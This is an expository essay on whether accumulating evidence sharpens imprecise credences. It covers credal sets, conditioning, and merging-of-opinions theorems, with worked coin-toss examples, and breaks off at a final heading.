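# Does accumulating evidence make imprecise credences precise?

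## What does it mean for evidence to make an imprecise credence sharper?

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Bayesian epistemology holds that a rational agent's credences form a single probability function, which assigns 1 to whatever must be true and adds up correctly over mutually exclusive alternatives. Many philosophers and statisticians think this demands too much exactness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the problem with the claim that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 is the right credence in that claim, why not 0.75001? These critics instead represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, called a credal set, and say that the agent has imprecise credences. The question is whether this set shrinks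 towards a single function as evidence comes in.

Learning with one function follows one rule. The agent starts from a prior, the probability function it has before the evidence arrives. On learning that E is true, and nothing more, it moves its credence in any proposition X to the share of E's probability that falls on X:

p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E)

Conditioning on evidence E replaces the credence p(X) with the posterior, p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E). Bayes' rule rewrites the numerator as p(E | X) × p(X), which shows how far the credence should move. For example, if E was twice as likely given X as it was overall, credence in X doubles.

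### From one prior to a set of them

The usual reason for holding a set of credence functions is that the evidence can be too thin to pick out a single number. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first contains fifty black and fifty white marbles, so a credence of 0.5 that a random draw will be black is well grounded. The second contains only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. The principle of indifference, which spreads credence equally over the possibilities when nothing favours any of them, still gives 0.5. Nothing is known about the colours in the third urn, and there the principle's answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. It gives 0.5 if they are divided into "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are divided by the eleven basic colour words of English. The philosopher James Joyce,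 whose view Vallinder goes on to criticise, concludes that adopting any single number for the second or third urn amounts to acting on evidence one does not have. A set of functions that covers many possible ratios avoids this problem.

A credal set gives each event a range of probabilities. The width of the credence in an event is the highest probability in that range minus the lowest, so a single probability function has width 0 everywhere. Width is a convenient summary, but it leaves out information such as how the probabilities of different events are related. For the urn of unknown ratio, the probabilities of black and white might each range from 0 to 1, and the ranges alone would not show that the two probabilities add up to 1 in every member of the set.

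The standard way to update a credal set is to condition every probability function in it on the evidence, using Bayes' rule. The updated functions form the new set. Functions that gave the evidence probability 0 drop out, because Bayes' rule is undefined for them. All the others stay, however badly they predicted the evidence.

### Three priors for one coin

Suppose an agent is about to watch tosses of a coin whose bias, or chance of landing heads, is unknown, and her credal set consists of three priors. Each is a Beta distribution over the possible biases, with two parameters, a and b. A Beta(a, b) prior works as if the agent had already seen a heads and b tails. It gives heads on the next toss a probability of a / (a + b), which becomes (a + y) / (a + b + n) after y heads in n real tosses. Beta(1,1) treats all biases alike and gives heads a probability of 0.5. Beta(1,9) strongly favours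 tails and gives heads 0.1, while Beta(9,1) favours heads just as strongly and gives it 0.9. Suppose the coin then lands heads in seven of ten tosses.

| Tosses | Heads | Beta(1,9) | Beta(1,1) | Beta(9,1) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.645 | 0.696 | 0.718 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.008 |

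After n tosses, the width here is always 8 / (10 + n), whatever the mix of heads and tails. Each lopsided prior is equivalent to ten imaginary tosses, and the two differ by eight in how many of those are heads. Every member of the set shares the real tosses, so that difference of eight is divided by a growing total. The width shrinks more slowly when the priors are equivalent to more tosses. With Beta(100,900) and Beta(900,100) as the lopsided pair, the opening width is the same 0.8, but it is still 0.727 after a hundred tosses and 0.4 after a thousand.

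A narrower range need not lie inside the old one. After a single toss that lands heads, the three-prior set puts heads on the next toss somewhere between 0.182 and 0.909. The width has fallen from 0.8 to 0.727, but the upper end has risen from 0.9. Under Bayes' rule, a function's present credence is the average of the credences it might move to, so the function that sets the upper end at 0.9 must, on some outcome, stay at 0.9 or rise above it. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) calls the tightening of a range constriction, and reports that conditioning cannot in general secure it for every outcome of an experiment. The range can, however, widen on every outcome, an effect known as dilation. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) characterises this effect for a range of cases.

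These figures all depend on conditioning every member, a rule that is harder to justify for sets than for a single function. In *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grove and Halpern (2009) start from Bas van Fraassen's result that, for a single function, conditioning is the only rule that meets two mild demands. The update must give probability 1 to what the agent has learned, and it must not depend on how one labels or subdivides the possibilities. For sets, Grove and Halpern list seven quite different rules that meet both demands. They can single out conditioning only with a longer list of axioms, which they admit is less compelling.

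The maximum likelihood rule, one of the rivals, can sharpen credences quickly because it keeps and conditions only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability. In the coin example, if the first toss lands heads, the rule keeps only Beta(9,1) and discards the other two priors, so one toss makes an imprecise credence precise, at 0.909. If the agent continues toss by toss to 70 heads in 100, it ends at 0.718. But if it takes in the hundred tosses as one piece of evidence, the prior that gave them the highest probability is Beta(1,1), and the agent ends at 0.696. The same data lead to different precise credences depending on how the agent divides them. Grove and Halpern note that this rule violates the requirement that learning B and then C should have the same result as learning both together. Conditioning every member satisfies that requirement but sharpens credences more slowly.

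### Sharp enough to act on

An agent rarely needs a width of exactly 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that imprecise credences will often be precise enough for the agent to act much as an ordinary Bayesian would. A credal set is effectively sharp for a given decision when it is narrow enough that the same choice is best under every probability function in it.

A ticket pays 1 if the next toss lands heads and nothing otherwise. Buying it has a positive expected gain under a member of the set if the probability that member gives to heads exceeds the price. At a price of 0.55, before any tosses, this is true only of Beta(9,1). After 70 heads in 100 tosses it is true of all three members, with expected gains of 0.095, 0.146 and 0.168, so the set is effectively sharp for this bet. The set is not sharp at a price of 0.70, because buying has a positive expected gain under the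 member that gives heads 0.718 but a negative one under those that give 0.645 and 0.696. Decision theorists have long disputed what a rational agent should do when the members disagree in this way.

More tosses do not necessarily end the disagreement. After 700 heads in 1,000, the members give heads 0.694, 0.6996 and 0.702, so they still disagree about whether to buy the ticket at 0.70. If the share of heads stays at exactly 70 per cent, they will always disagree at that price, because the two lopsided priors approach 0.70 from opposite sides. But the disagreement matters less, since no member now expects to gain or lose more than about 0.006 by buying. Conversely, all three priors favour buying at a price of 0.05 before anyone has tossed the coin, when the width is 0.8. Whether a credal set is sharp enough depends on the choice the agent faces, and a small width is neither required nor always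 sufficient.

### Three things that might sharpen

So far we have used the coin only to predict the next toss. An agent may care about other things, and the same evidence can have very different effects on how precise their credences about those things are.

Some propositions are about a hidden parameter or state behind the observations, such as the coin's bias. Before any tosses, the three priors give the proposition that the bias is above 0.7 probabilities from nearly 0 to 0.96. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, these probabilities still range from 0.11 to 0.67, although the predictions for the next toss are within 0.073 of each other. After 700 heads in 1,000, the range is 0.34 to 0.56. The three distributions over the bias move closer together as tosses accumulate, but each one also narrows, so two distributions with nearly the same centre can still place much of their probability on different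 sides of a threshold such as 0.7.

For this reason theorists like to measure agreement over all events at once. The total variation distance between two probability functions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the next toss alone, this is the difference between their probabilities for heads. Over all future tosses, it is much larger. Between the functions that started as Beta(1,9) and Beta(9,1), it begins at 0.996 and is still about 0.59 after the hundred tosses and 0.22 after the thousand. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, follow the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in saying that two opinions merge when this distance goes to 0 as the evidence grows.

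Credences can be precise about a prediction but very imprecise about the hidden state behind it. Joyce imagines an urn in which every coin is paired with one of the opposite bias, so that a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads comes with one at 0.2. Someone draws a coin at random. Every credence function that respects this symmetry assigns 0.5 to heads on the first toss, so the width is 0, yet the functions may assign anything from 0 to 0.5 to the proposition that the coin's bias exceeds 0.7. In medicine, the hidden state is usually what matters. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, use the example of a doctor who wants to know about a patient's health but has only a test result and the test's error rates. They show that for some very wide credal sets, an agent could learn by observing the quantity of interest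 directly, but can learn nothing if there is even a tiny chance of a misreading.

Evidence also need not sharpen credences about events that the data never reveal. Suppose a second coin is in a locked box, the agent has the same three priors about it, and every member of the set treats the two coins as unrelated. A thousand tosses of the coin on the table reduce the width for its next toss to 0.008. For the coin in the box, the members stay at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the width stays at 0.8. The agent has updated correctly, but the tosses carry no information about the other coin. Stewart and Nielsen's framework excludes such cases by assuming that the agent's information "eventually captures all propositions of interest". This assumption is harmless for propositions about the coin on the table, but it is substantial when the agent must choose today and the propositions of interest are about,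 say, the climate in 2080.

On the optimistic view, enough shared evidence washes out the differences between priors, so an imprecise credence moves toward a precise one as evidence accumulates. Merging theorems give conditions under which this must happen. Others doubt that evidence always has this effect, because an agent whose credal set is wide enough to reflect real ignorance may keep the same range of credence no matter how much evidence it receives. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

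## When must two people who see the same evidence come to agree?

The hope that evidence sharpens imprecise credences starts from the idea that two people with different priors will come to make similar forecasts if they see the same data and update by conditioning. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces this idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and credits the first general theorem to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the result as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". It is mainly hard to say what counts as too opinionated.

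### Two people and one coin

Ann is 99% confident that a coin is fair and 1% confident that it has a 0.7 chance of heads. Bob has these percentages reversed. So Ann gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.502, and Bob gives it 0.698.

Each toss multiplies a person's odds that the coin is biased by the probability of the result with the biased coin divided by its probability with the fair coin. Heads multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and tails by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In natural logarithms, heads adds 0.336 nats to the log odds and tails subtracts 0.511. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, the average gain per toss is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or about 0.082 nats. Ann's log odds start at −4.595, so on average she reaches even odds after about 56 tosses and 99% after about 112. The table shows what happens if exactly 70 per cent of the tosses land heads.

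| Tosses | Heads | Ann's credence in the biased coin | Bob's credence in the biased coin | Gap on the next toss | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.196 | 0.980 |
| 50 | 35 | 0.382 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.618 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 105 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The last column covers all future tosses at once. Ann and Bob disagree most about whether the share of heads will settle at 0.7 in the long run, and their probabilities that it will are their credences that the coin is biased.

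The results of actual tosses vary, so after 56 of them Ann's credence could easily be anywhere between 5% and 95%, because the standard deviation of her log odds is about 2.9 nats. Even after 112 tosses, she has roughly an 11% chance of still favouring the fair coin. If the coin is fair, the evidence favours that hypothesis at a slightly faster rate, 0.087 nats per toss, and Bob changes his mind instead, reaching even odds after about 53 tosses.

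All of this depends on Ann giving the biased coin a 1% chance at the start. If she had given it 0%, no number of heads would change her mind, because her odds on it would be 0, and 0 multiplied by any factor is still 0.

### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

Let P be Ann's prior and Q be Bob's, each a probability function over all infinite sequences of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if Q gives probability 0 to every event to which P gives probability 0. In other words, Ann has ruled out nothing that Bob takes seriously. Let P_n and Q_n be the two functions after both people have conditioned on the first n observations, and let d be the total variation distance. The theorem is:

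If Q ≪ P, then d(P_n, Q_n) → 0 as n → ∞, with Q-probability 1.

So Bob gives probability 1 to the claim that his and Ann's opinions will merge. If each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, Ann does too, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains.

The condition depends only on which events each prior gives probability 0. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two priors can satisfy it when one gives an event 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, but violate it when one gives an event 0 and the other gives it 0.000001. Ann and Bob are about as far apart as two people can be without violating it.

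### Why the opinions merge

The proof turns on the likelihood ratio, the probability that Bob's prior gave to the data so far divided by the probability that Ann's gave:

Z_n = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)

The ratio starts at 1. If the first toss lands heads, it rises to 0.698/0.502, about 1.39, and if the toss lands tails, it falls to 0.302/0.498, about 0.61. Weighted by Ann's probabilities, these two values average 0.502 × (0.698/0.502) + 0.498 × (0.302/0.498). Ann's probabilities cancel, leaving Bob's, which add up to 1. The same cancellation occurs at every later toss, so Ann's expected value for the ratio after the next toss is always its current value.

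A sequence with this property is a martingale. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never falls below 0 converges, with probability 1, to a finite limit. If the ratio swung between 1 and 2 for ever, a gambler could make unlimited gains from fair bets by repeatedly buying it at 1 and selling it at 2. In the example, the limit Z is 99 if the coin is biased and 1/99 if it is fair. Ann's expected value of Z is 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 1/99 = 1, the ratio's starting value.

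The ratio moves only when one person predicts an observation better than the other. Once it has settled, then, neither can have much of an edge on anything still to come. The distance between the two opinions is half the proportional change in the ratio that Ann still expects:

d(P_n, Q_n) = ½ × E_P[ |Z/Z_n − 1| given x₁, …, xₙ ]

As Z_n approaches Z, this goes to 0. Convergence can fail only on sequences to which Ann gives probability 0, and absolute continuity guarantees that Bob gives them 0 as well. It also guarantees that weighting P by Z gives back all of Q, which the formula requires. If Ann excludes the biased coin, absolute continuity fails. The ratio then settles at 0.01 if the coin is fair and grows without limit if it is biased, so weighting P by Z gives back only the 1% of Bob's probability that he had placed on the fair coin.

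### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with the truth

Doob also proved a theorem about a single person. For any event A that the observations eventually settle, a Bayesian with prior P assigns probability 1 to the claim that her credence in A will go to 1 if A is true and to 0 if A is false. Stewart and Nielsen derive this from the same martingale theorem, since a person's credence in A is a martingale. Statisticians usually state the result for a hidden parameter such as the bias of a coin. The version in Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) requires that different values of the parameter lead to different distributions of observations. The person's credence then gathers around the true value, except perhaps on a set of values to which she gave probability 0.

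Doob's theorem concerns whether one person's credence in a single proposition approaches the truth, and it doesn't require absolute continuity. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns whether two people's probabilities approach each other over all events at once, including future events whose truth neither person yet knows. Liang illustrates the difference with a coin. If two people observe the same tosses, Doob's theorem implies that each will eventually learn the coin's bias. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that their probabilities will also become close for every event about the rest of the sequence, such as whether more than half of the remaining tosses will land heads.

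The two theorems are most similar when Q stands for the actual process that produces the data. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) presents this reading alongside the usual one. On this reading, absolute continuity requires that Ann has not excluded the true process, and merging means that her forecasts become accurate.

Doob's theorem allows an exception for a set of parameter values to which the agent gives probability 0, and that set can include every value but one. In Liang's example, an agent is certain that a parameter equals 0. She will never learn that it has any other value, yet the theorem holds for her because she gave all the other values probability 0.

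### Where the guarantee stops

Both theorems cover only events that the whole stream of data would settle, so they don't apply to cases like the coin in the locked box. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives a similar example, in which the tosses reveal a coin's bias but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. If Ann gives 90% to a quarter and Bob gives 10%, absolute continuity doesn't guarantee that they will come to agree, even though neither has ruled out anything that the other allows.

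The theorem also does not specify how long agreement will take. The waiting time is fairly insensitive to how sceptical Ann is, since it grows with the logarithm of her prior odds against the biased coin. If she had given the biased coin one chance in a million, she would reach even odds after about 168 tosses instead of 56. The waiting time is far more sensitive to how similar the hypotheses are. If the rival to the fair coin had a 0.51 chance of heads, and that were the true chance, she would need about 23,000 tosses to get from her original 1% to even odds.

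Evidence can also push people apart in the meantime. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts forecasting an election with two candidates from each of two parties. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. When they learn who has won the primaries, the first expert drops to 1/3 and the second rises to 2/3, because one thinks the party has nominated its weaker candidate and the other thinks it has nominated its stronger one. Evidence moves two people in opposite directions exactly when one thinks it is likelier if the proposition is true and the other thinks it is likelier if the proposition is false. This can't happen to Ann and Bob over which coin they have, because they agree on how likely heads is with each coin.

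Vovk gives a result that holds at every finite stage. He pairs each forecaster with a sceptic who starts with a capital of 1 and bets at the odds the forecaster announces. The sceptics can bet so that the product of their capitals grows with the accumulated disagreement between the forecasters. Suppose one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the other always gives it 0.7. After 108 tosses, whatever their results, the product of the sceptics' capitals is 100, so at least one sceptic has a capital of ten or more. Two people therefore cannot keep disagreeing about the next observation without at least one of them building up a bad record, though a person with a bad record might still refuse to change her mind.

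The qualification "with probability 1" also needs care, because it refers to the agents' own probabilities. Suppose the coin really has a 0.9 chance of heads, which Ann and Bob both rule out. Ann then reaches even odds on the 0.7 coin after about 18 tosses. Before long both are practically certain of the false claim that the chance is 0.7, and they stay certain even though nine tosses in ten land heads. If the true chance were about 0.603, the tosses would on average favour neither of the two coins, and each person's log odds would wander for ever. Bob's are always 9.19 above Ann's, so she would infinitely often be nearly certain of the fair coin while he was nearly certain of the other. The theorem allows this, because both priors gave probability 0 to the set of all such sequences.

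### When one person has ruled something out

Absolute continuity is nearly the weakest condition that guarantees merging. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994 that merging requires it. In Pomatto and colleagues' version, if Ann's prior gives every finite run of observations a positive probability and her opinions merge with Bob's, then Bob's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to hers.

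Nielsen and Stewart work out what happens when the condition fails. Any prior Q splits into two parts relative to P:

Q = δ × Q_a + (1 − δ) × Q_s

Bob's probability function is a mixture, δQ_a + (1 − δ)Q_s, where Q_a is absolutely continuous with respect to Ann's function P, and Q_s puts all its probability on an event to which P gives probability 0. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of Bob's opinion Ann has left open. Nielsen and Stewart assume that the evidence eventually settles every event in question, and that Ann can condition on any finite evidence that Bob can. They prove that Bob must then give probability δ to the distance between their probabilities going to 0, and probability 1 − δ to its going to 1. He cannot coherently expect the distance to settle at 0.6, or to go up and down forever.

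If Ann rules out the biased coin, Bob's δ is 0.01, and he is 99% confident that he and Ann will end up as far apart as two opinions can be. Ann is certain that they will come to agree, because Bob does not rule out the fair coin.

Two opinions can be at the maximum distance of 1 and still nearly agree about the next few tosses. In the case above, the two forecasts for the next toss settle at 0.5 and 0.7, and the distance of 1 comes from events about the infinite sequence. For some pairs, the distance comes only from such events. Suppose Carla spreads her credence evenly over all possible biases, while Dan is certain that the bias is exactly 0.7. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Carla gives heads 0.6996 and Dan gives it 0.7. Yet Dan gives probability 1, and Carla probability 0, to the proposition that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.7, and no number of tosses will change that. Their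 distance on Blackwell and Dubins's measure therefore stays at 1, although they would hardly disagree about a bet on the next ten tosses. So an agent who needs to be effectively sharp only about near-term events needs much less than merging.

Nielsen and Stewart think rationality does not require absolute continuity. When there are as many possibilities as points on a line, every prior has to give probability 0 to some of them, and there is no prior with respect to which all the others are absolutely continuous. The philosopher John Earman suggested that decisions about what to give probability 0 help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this makes agreement on the zeros true by definition, so it cannot show that actual researchers start out agreeing. They seem right about the general case. But for a short list of rival hypotheses, the condition is easy to meet,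 because Ann only needs to give each one a probability above 0.

The theorem also requires both probability functions to be countably additive, meaning that probabilities add up correctly over infinite lists of mutually exclusive events as well as finite ones. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference, the usual foundation for subjective probability, do not require this. Pomatto and colleagues show that two people can satisfy Savage's axioms, start with compatible opinions, and still disagree forever.

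### Are the theorems a reason to worry about Bayesians?

Bayesians have often cited these results to show that subjective priors do no lasting harm. Belot thinks the results count against Bayesianism. He imagines an agent who sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it has some property, such as being periodic. Any finite stretch of digits is compatible with either answer. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the agent has seen, some continuation would bring her credence that the sequence has the property to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

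Such an agent is easy to fool. A sequence of digits can raise her credence to one half or more, bring it back down, and repeat this forever, so that she never stops changing her mind. Belot proves that for an open-minded prior such sequences are typical in a topological sense, the sense in which irrational numbers are typical and rational ones are exceptions. Yet by Doob's theorem the agent must give probability 0 to the set of sequences on which she fails. According to Belot, Bayesianism therefore forbids "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

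This does not affect Ann and Bob much. Belot accepts that, for coin tosses and any other process with finitely many outcomes, updating a prior that gives some weight to every neighbourhood of possible chances is essentially sure to lead to the truth. But he reports the statistician David Freedman's finding that, with infinitely many possible outcomes, typical priors fail for typical hypotheses. The agent is equally confident of success in both cases.

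Belot anticipates two replies. A Bayesian might dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies, like the possibility that all experience is a dream. Belot answers that observation eventually refutes every false hypothesis in his problem, which is not true of sceptical scenarios. The Bayesian might instead forbid open-minded priors, but someone who is unsure whether a physical system is chaotic or periodic has good reason to think that no finite record would settle the question.

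*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that most of the worry goes away if we understand convergence in terms of arbitrarily large but finite numbers of observations. On this milder claim, for any level of confidence short of certainty, there is some number of observations after which the agent expects, with that confidence, to be close to the truth. But part of Belot's complaint remains, since the agent must still expect to do as well on his problem as on estimating the bias of a coin.

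Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that the topological standard itself requires extreme prior credences, for example about the long-run behaviour of relative frequencies. In a topologically typical sequence, the share of 1s never settles down. Anyone who based her credences on this notion of typicality would have to be practically certain, before seeing any data, that frequencies do not converge. This seems to me the stronger of the two replies, because it removes the reason for thinking that a set with probability 0 is actually large.

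Another response is to give up countable additivity, and with it the convergence theorems that depend on it. Adam Elga, and later Nielsen and Stewart, described credences of this kind that let people doubt that their own credences will converge. Gong et al. point out a serious drawback, which is that such credences can be deceptive, meaning they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

Cisewski and colleagues propose a different standard, under which opinions are modest if new facts can resolve the disputes between them. They rely on Blackwell and Dubins to determine when new facts can do this, so their standard has the same condition about which events are given probability zero. The standard also applies to a single agent with imprecise credences, since the members of her credal set are rival opinions.

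## Does agreement between pairs carry over to a whole set of priors?

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem compares two priors at a time, but a credal set can have infinitely many members. Suppose infinitely many forecasters watch one coin. Forecaster 0 gives every toss a 0.5 chance of landing heads. Forecaster 1 agrees about every toss except toss 1, which she gives 0.75. Forecaster 2 makes the same exception for toss 2, and so on. All of them give probability 0 to the same events, so any two of them merge. Any two agree about all future tosses once both of their special tosses are over. But after n tosses, however large n is, forecaster n + 1 gives heads on the next toss 0.75 while forecaster 0 gives it 0.5. If these opinions make up one agent's credal set, her credence in heads on the next toss always ranges from 0.5 to 0.75.

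Each pair has a date by which it agrees, but the panel has no common date. A credal set C sharpens in the full sense only if its members merge uniformly. For any tolerance, there must be a number of observations after which every two members are within that tolerance of each other and stay there:

sup d(P_n, Q_n) → 0, over all P and Q in C

Here "sup" stands for the least number that none of the distances exceeds.

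### A set with finitely many extreme points

In 1954, Leonard Savage showed that finitely many investigators come to agree on which of a finite list of hypotheses is true if they agree at the outset on which hypotheses have probability 0 and on how likely each hypothesis makes the observations. Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended this kind of result to sets of priors in their 1990 paper *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*, which also appears as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999).

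Stewart and Nielsen's theorem concerns closed, convex sets. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. An extreme point is a member that is not a weighted average of other members, like a corner of a polygon. According to the theorem, if such a set has finitely many extreme points that generate all the rest, and all its members are absolutely continuous with respect to one another, then every member gives probability 1 to the set's merging uniformly.

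The proof needs little beyond Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Call the extreme points P₁, …, P_k. Any other member R is a weighted average of them, with weights α₁, …, α_k. When the agent learns E and conditions every member, R becomes

R(A | E) = β₁P₁(A | E) + … + β_kP_k(A | E), where βᵢ = αᵢPᵢ(E) / R(E)

So R is still a weighted average of the same extreme points, with more weight on those that predicted E well. An average lies between the highest and lowest of the numbers averaged, so any two members of the set differ on the probability of an event A by no more than some pair of extreme points does. The largest distance in the set is therefore the largest distance between extreme points. There are only k(k − 1)/2 pairs of extreme points, and each pair merges with probability 1. By the time the slowest of these pairs has come within a given tolerance, every pair in the set has too.

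Suppose Ann's 1% credence in the biased coin and Bob's 99% are the extreme points of a set that contains every credence in between. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, Ann's and Bob's credences are 0.026 apart, so no two members of the set are further apart than that. The prior of a member who began at 50% was an equal mixture of Ann's and Bob's. Her posterior is a mixture of theirs with about 1% of the weight on Ann's and 99% on Bob's, because Bob's prior gave the data nearly a hundred times the probability that Ann's did.

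Stewart and Nielsen add that the result covers any subset of such a set. Beta(1,9), Beta(1,1) and Beta(9,1) therefore merge uniformly, as does any set of their mixtures.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

Suppose an agent thinks the biased coin is at most as likely as the fair one but can name no lower limit, so her set contains every credence in the biased coin above 0 and up to 0.5. The set is convex and its members assign probability 0 to the same events, but it is not closed, because it excludes 0. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the member that began at 0.5 is at 0.9997. The member that began at one in a million is at only 0.004, and members that began lower are still closer to 0. The data favour the biased coin by a factor of more than 3,700, yet the width of her credence in it has grown from 0.5 to almost 1.

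Setting a floor on the credences in the set helps. If the floor is one in a million, the set has two extreme points, and with 70 per cent heads every member's credence in the biased coin passes 99% by about toss 224. Adding 0 to the set does not help, because that member would have ruled out the biased coin altogether.

The requirement of finitely many extreme points is just as hard to relax. Schervish and Seidenfeld considered sets whose extreme points form a compact set, which means, roughly, that for any standard of closeness, finitely many of them come close to all the others. Cisewski and colleagues explain that the result depends on how one measures closeness. If closeness means a small total variation distance, the theorem guarantees only that any two members are probably close at a late enough date, and there may be no date after which all of them stay close.

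Another panel shows how this can happen. Each forecaster thinks the coin is fair, except that she gives a probability of 1 in 2^m to a trick that would make one particular run of m + 1 tosses all land heads. For each m there are 2^m such forecasters, and their runs follow one another without overlapping. Forecasters with long runs hardly differ from someone who is sure the coin is fair, so adding that person makes the panel compact.

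Suppose that the first m tosses of a long run all land heads. The forecaster who suspected a trick in that run multiplies her odds on it by 2^m, to about even, and gives the last toss of the run about a 0.75 chance of heads. This is unlikely to happen to any particular forecaster. But among the 2^m forecasters with runs of the same length, the chance that it happens to at least one is always above 63 per cent, so with probability 1 it happens for infinitely many values of m. The panel's forecasts for the next toss therefore keep differing by about 0.25, at longer and longer intervals.

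Under a looser definition, two priors are close if they give similar probabilities to events in any fixed, finite stretch of tosses. Schervish and Seidenfeld found that compactness under this definition does not guarantee even the weaker kind of merging. The panel in which each forecaster singles out one toss is compact in this sense, since forecaster 1,001 matches forecaster 0 exactly over the first thousand tosses, but its gap of 0.25 never closes.

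Finally, the members must be countably additive. Cisewski and colleagues describe an agent who thinks that a coin is fair for now but that its chance of heads will eventually switch for good, to either 0.1 or 0.9. She is certain that the switch will come but gives probability 0 to its coming at any particular toss. This is possible only if her probabilities are not countably additive. On either hypothesis, she gives every finite record the same probability as if the coin were fair, so her credence of one half in each hypothesis never moves. A credal set with two extreme points, one that starts with probability 0.1 for a switch to 0.9 and one that starts with probability 0.9, would therefore keep a width of 0.8 for ever.

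### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Conditioning applies when the agent becomes certain of what she has learned. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that only changes how probable various possibilities are. If E₁, …, E_m are mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true, and experience gives them new probabilities, then the agent's credence in any proposition A becomes

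P_new(A) = P_old(A | E₁) × P_new(E₁) + … + P_old(A | E_m) × P_new(E_m)

Her credences conditional on each possibility stay the same. If one possibility gets probability 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

*Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (Caprio and Gong 2023) illustrates the rule with a hospital about to try a new operation on three patients. The staff hear that another hospital succeeded in 80 cases out of 100. They cannot condition on this, because it is not one of the eight possible results of their own three operations, but it bears on how many will succeed. If they treat their patients as a random sample from the other hospital's hundred, they assign probability 0.508 to three successes, 0.391 to two, 0.094 to one and 0.007 to none. The other hospital's figure gives no information about the order of successes and failures, so if the staff regarded all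 orders as equally likely before, they still do.

Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, showed that the opinions of people who update by probability kinematics still merge if the evidence is uncertain but "solid", meaning that everyone comes away with the same new probabilities for the E's. For example, Ann and Bob might both glimpse a coin toss through fog and end up 80% confident that it landed heads. Besides the usual condition about probability 0, the theorem has two others. A person's present credence must equal the average of her possible future credences, as it does under Bayes' rule. And no update, however late, may raise an event from a negligible probability to a substantial one, where "negligible" is held to the same standard at every stage.

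Merging can fail if the evidence is "fluid". The philosopher Hartry Field proposed that experience fixes the factor by which a person's odds change, so the new probability depends on the old one. A glimpse that multiplies the odds on heads by 4 takes Ann from 0.502 to 0.80 and Bob from 0.698 to 0.90. If later glimpses grow fainter, their combined effect may have a limit. Suppose all the evidence Ann and Bob ever get multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 100 in total. Then Ann ends at about 0.50 and Bob at 0.9999.

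Stewart and Nielsen extend Huttegger's positive result to sets with finitely many extreme points. They could not just repeat Schervish and Seidenfeld's proof, because Jeffrey's rule can turn a convex set into a nonconvex one. Their example has four possible worlds and two priors, P = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) and Q = (1/8, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8). After an experience, the first two worlds together have probability 2/3 and the last two 1/3. P becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) and Q becomes (2/15, 8/15, 2/9, 1/9).

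A mixture of the new functions with weight 4/9 on P gives the third world probability 16/81 and the first world 2/9. Only one mixture of the old functions, with weight 3/8 on P, gives the third world 16/81 after updating, and it gives the first world 22/111, which is less than 2/9. The two kinds of mixture differ because updating a mixture of the old functions shifts its weights separately within each pair of worlds. The set still merges, because the distance between two updated members is at most a weighted average of the distances between extreme points after ordinary conditioning.

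A credence in a proposition that the data settle goes to 0 or 1 under ordinary conditioning, but under Jeffrey's rule agreement need not mean certainty. Stewart and Nielsen note that a credence that begins as the range from 0.1 to 0.9 might end up at exactly 0.8. The agent's credence is then precise, though she still doesn't know whether the proposition is true.

### How long the wait can be

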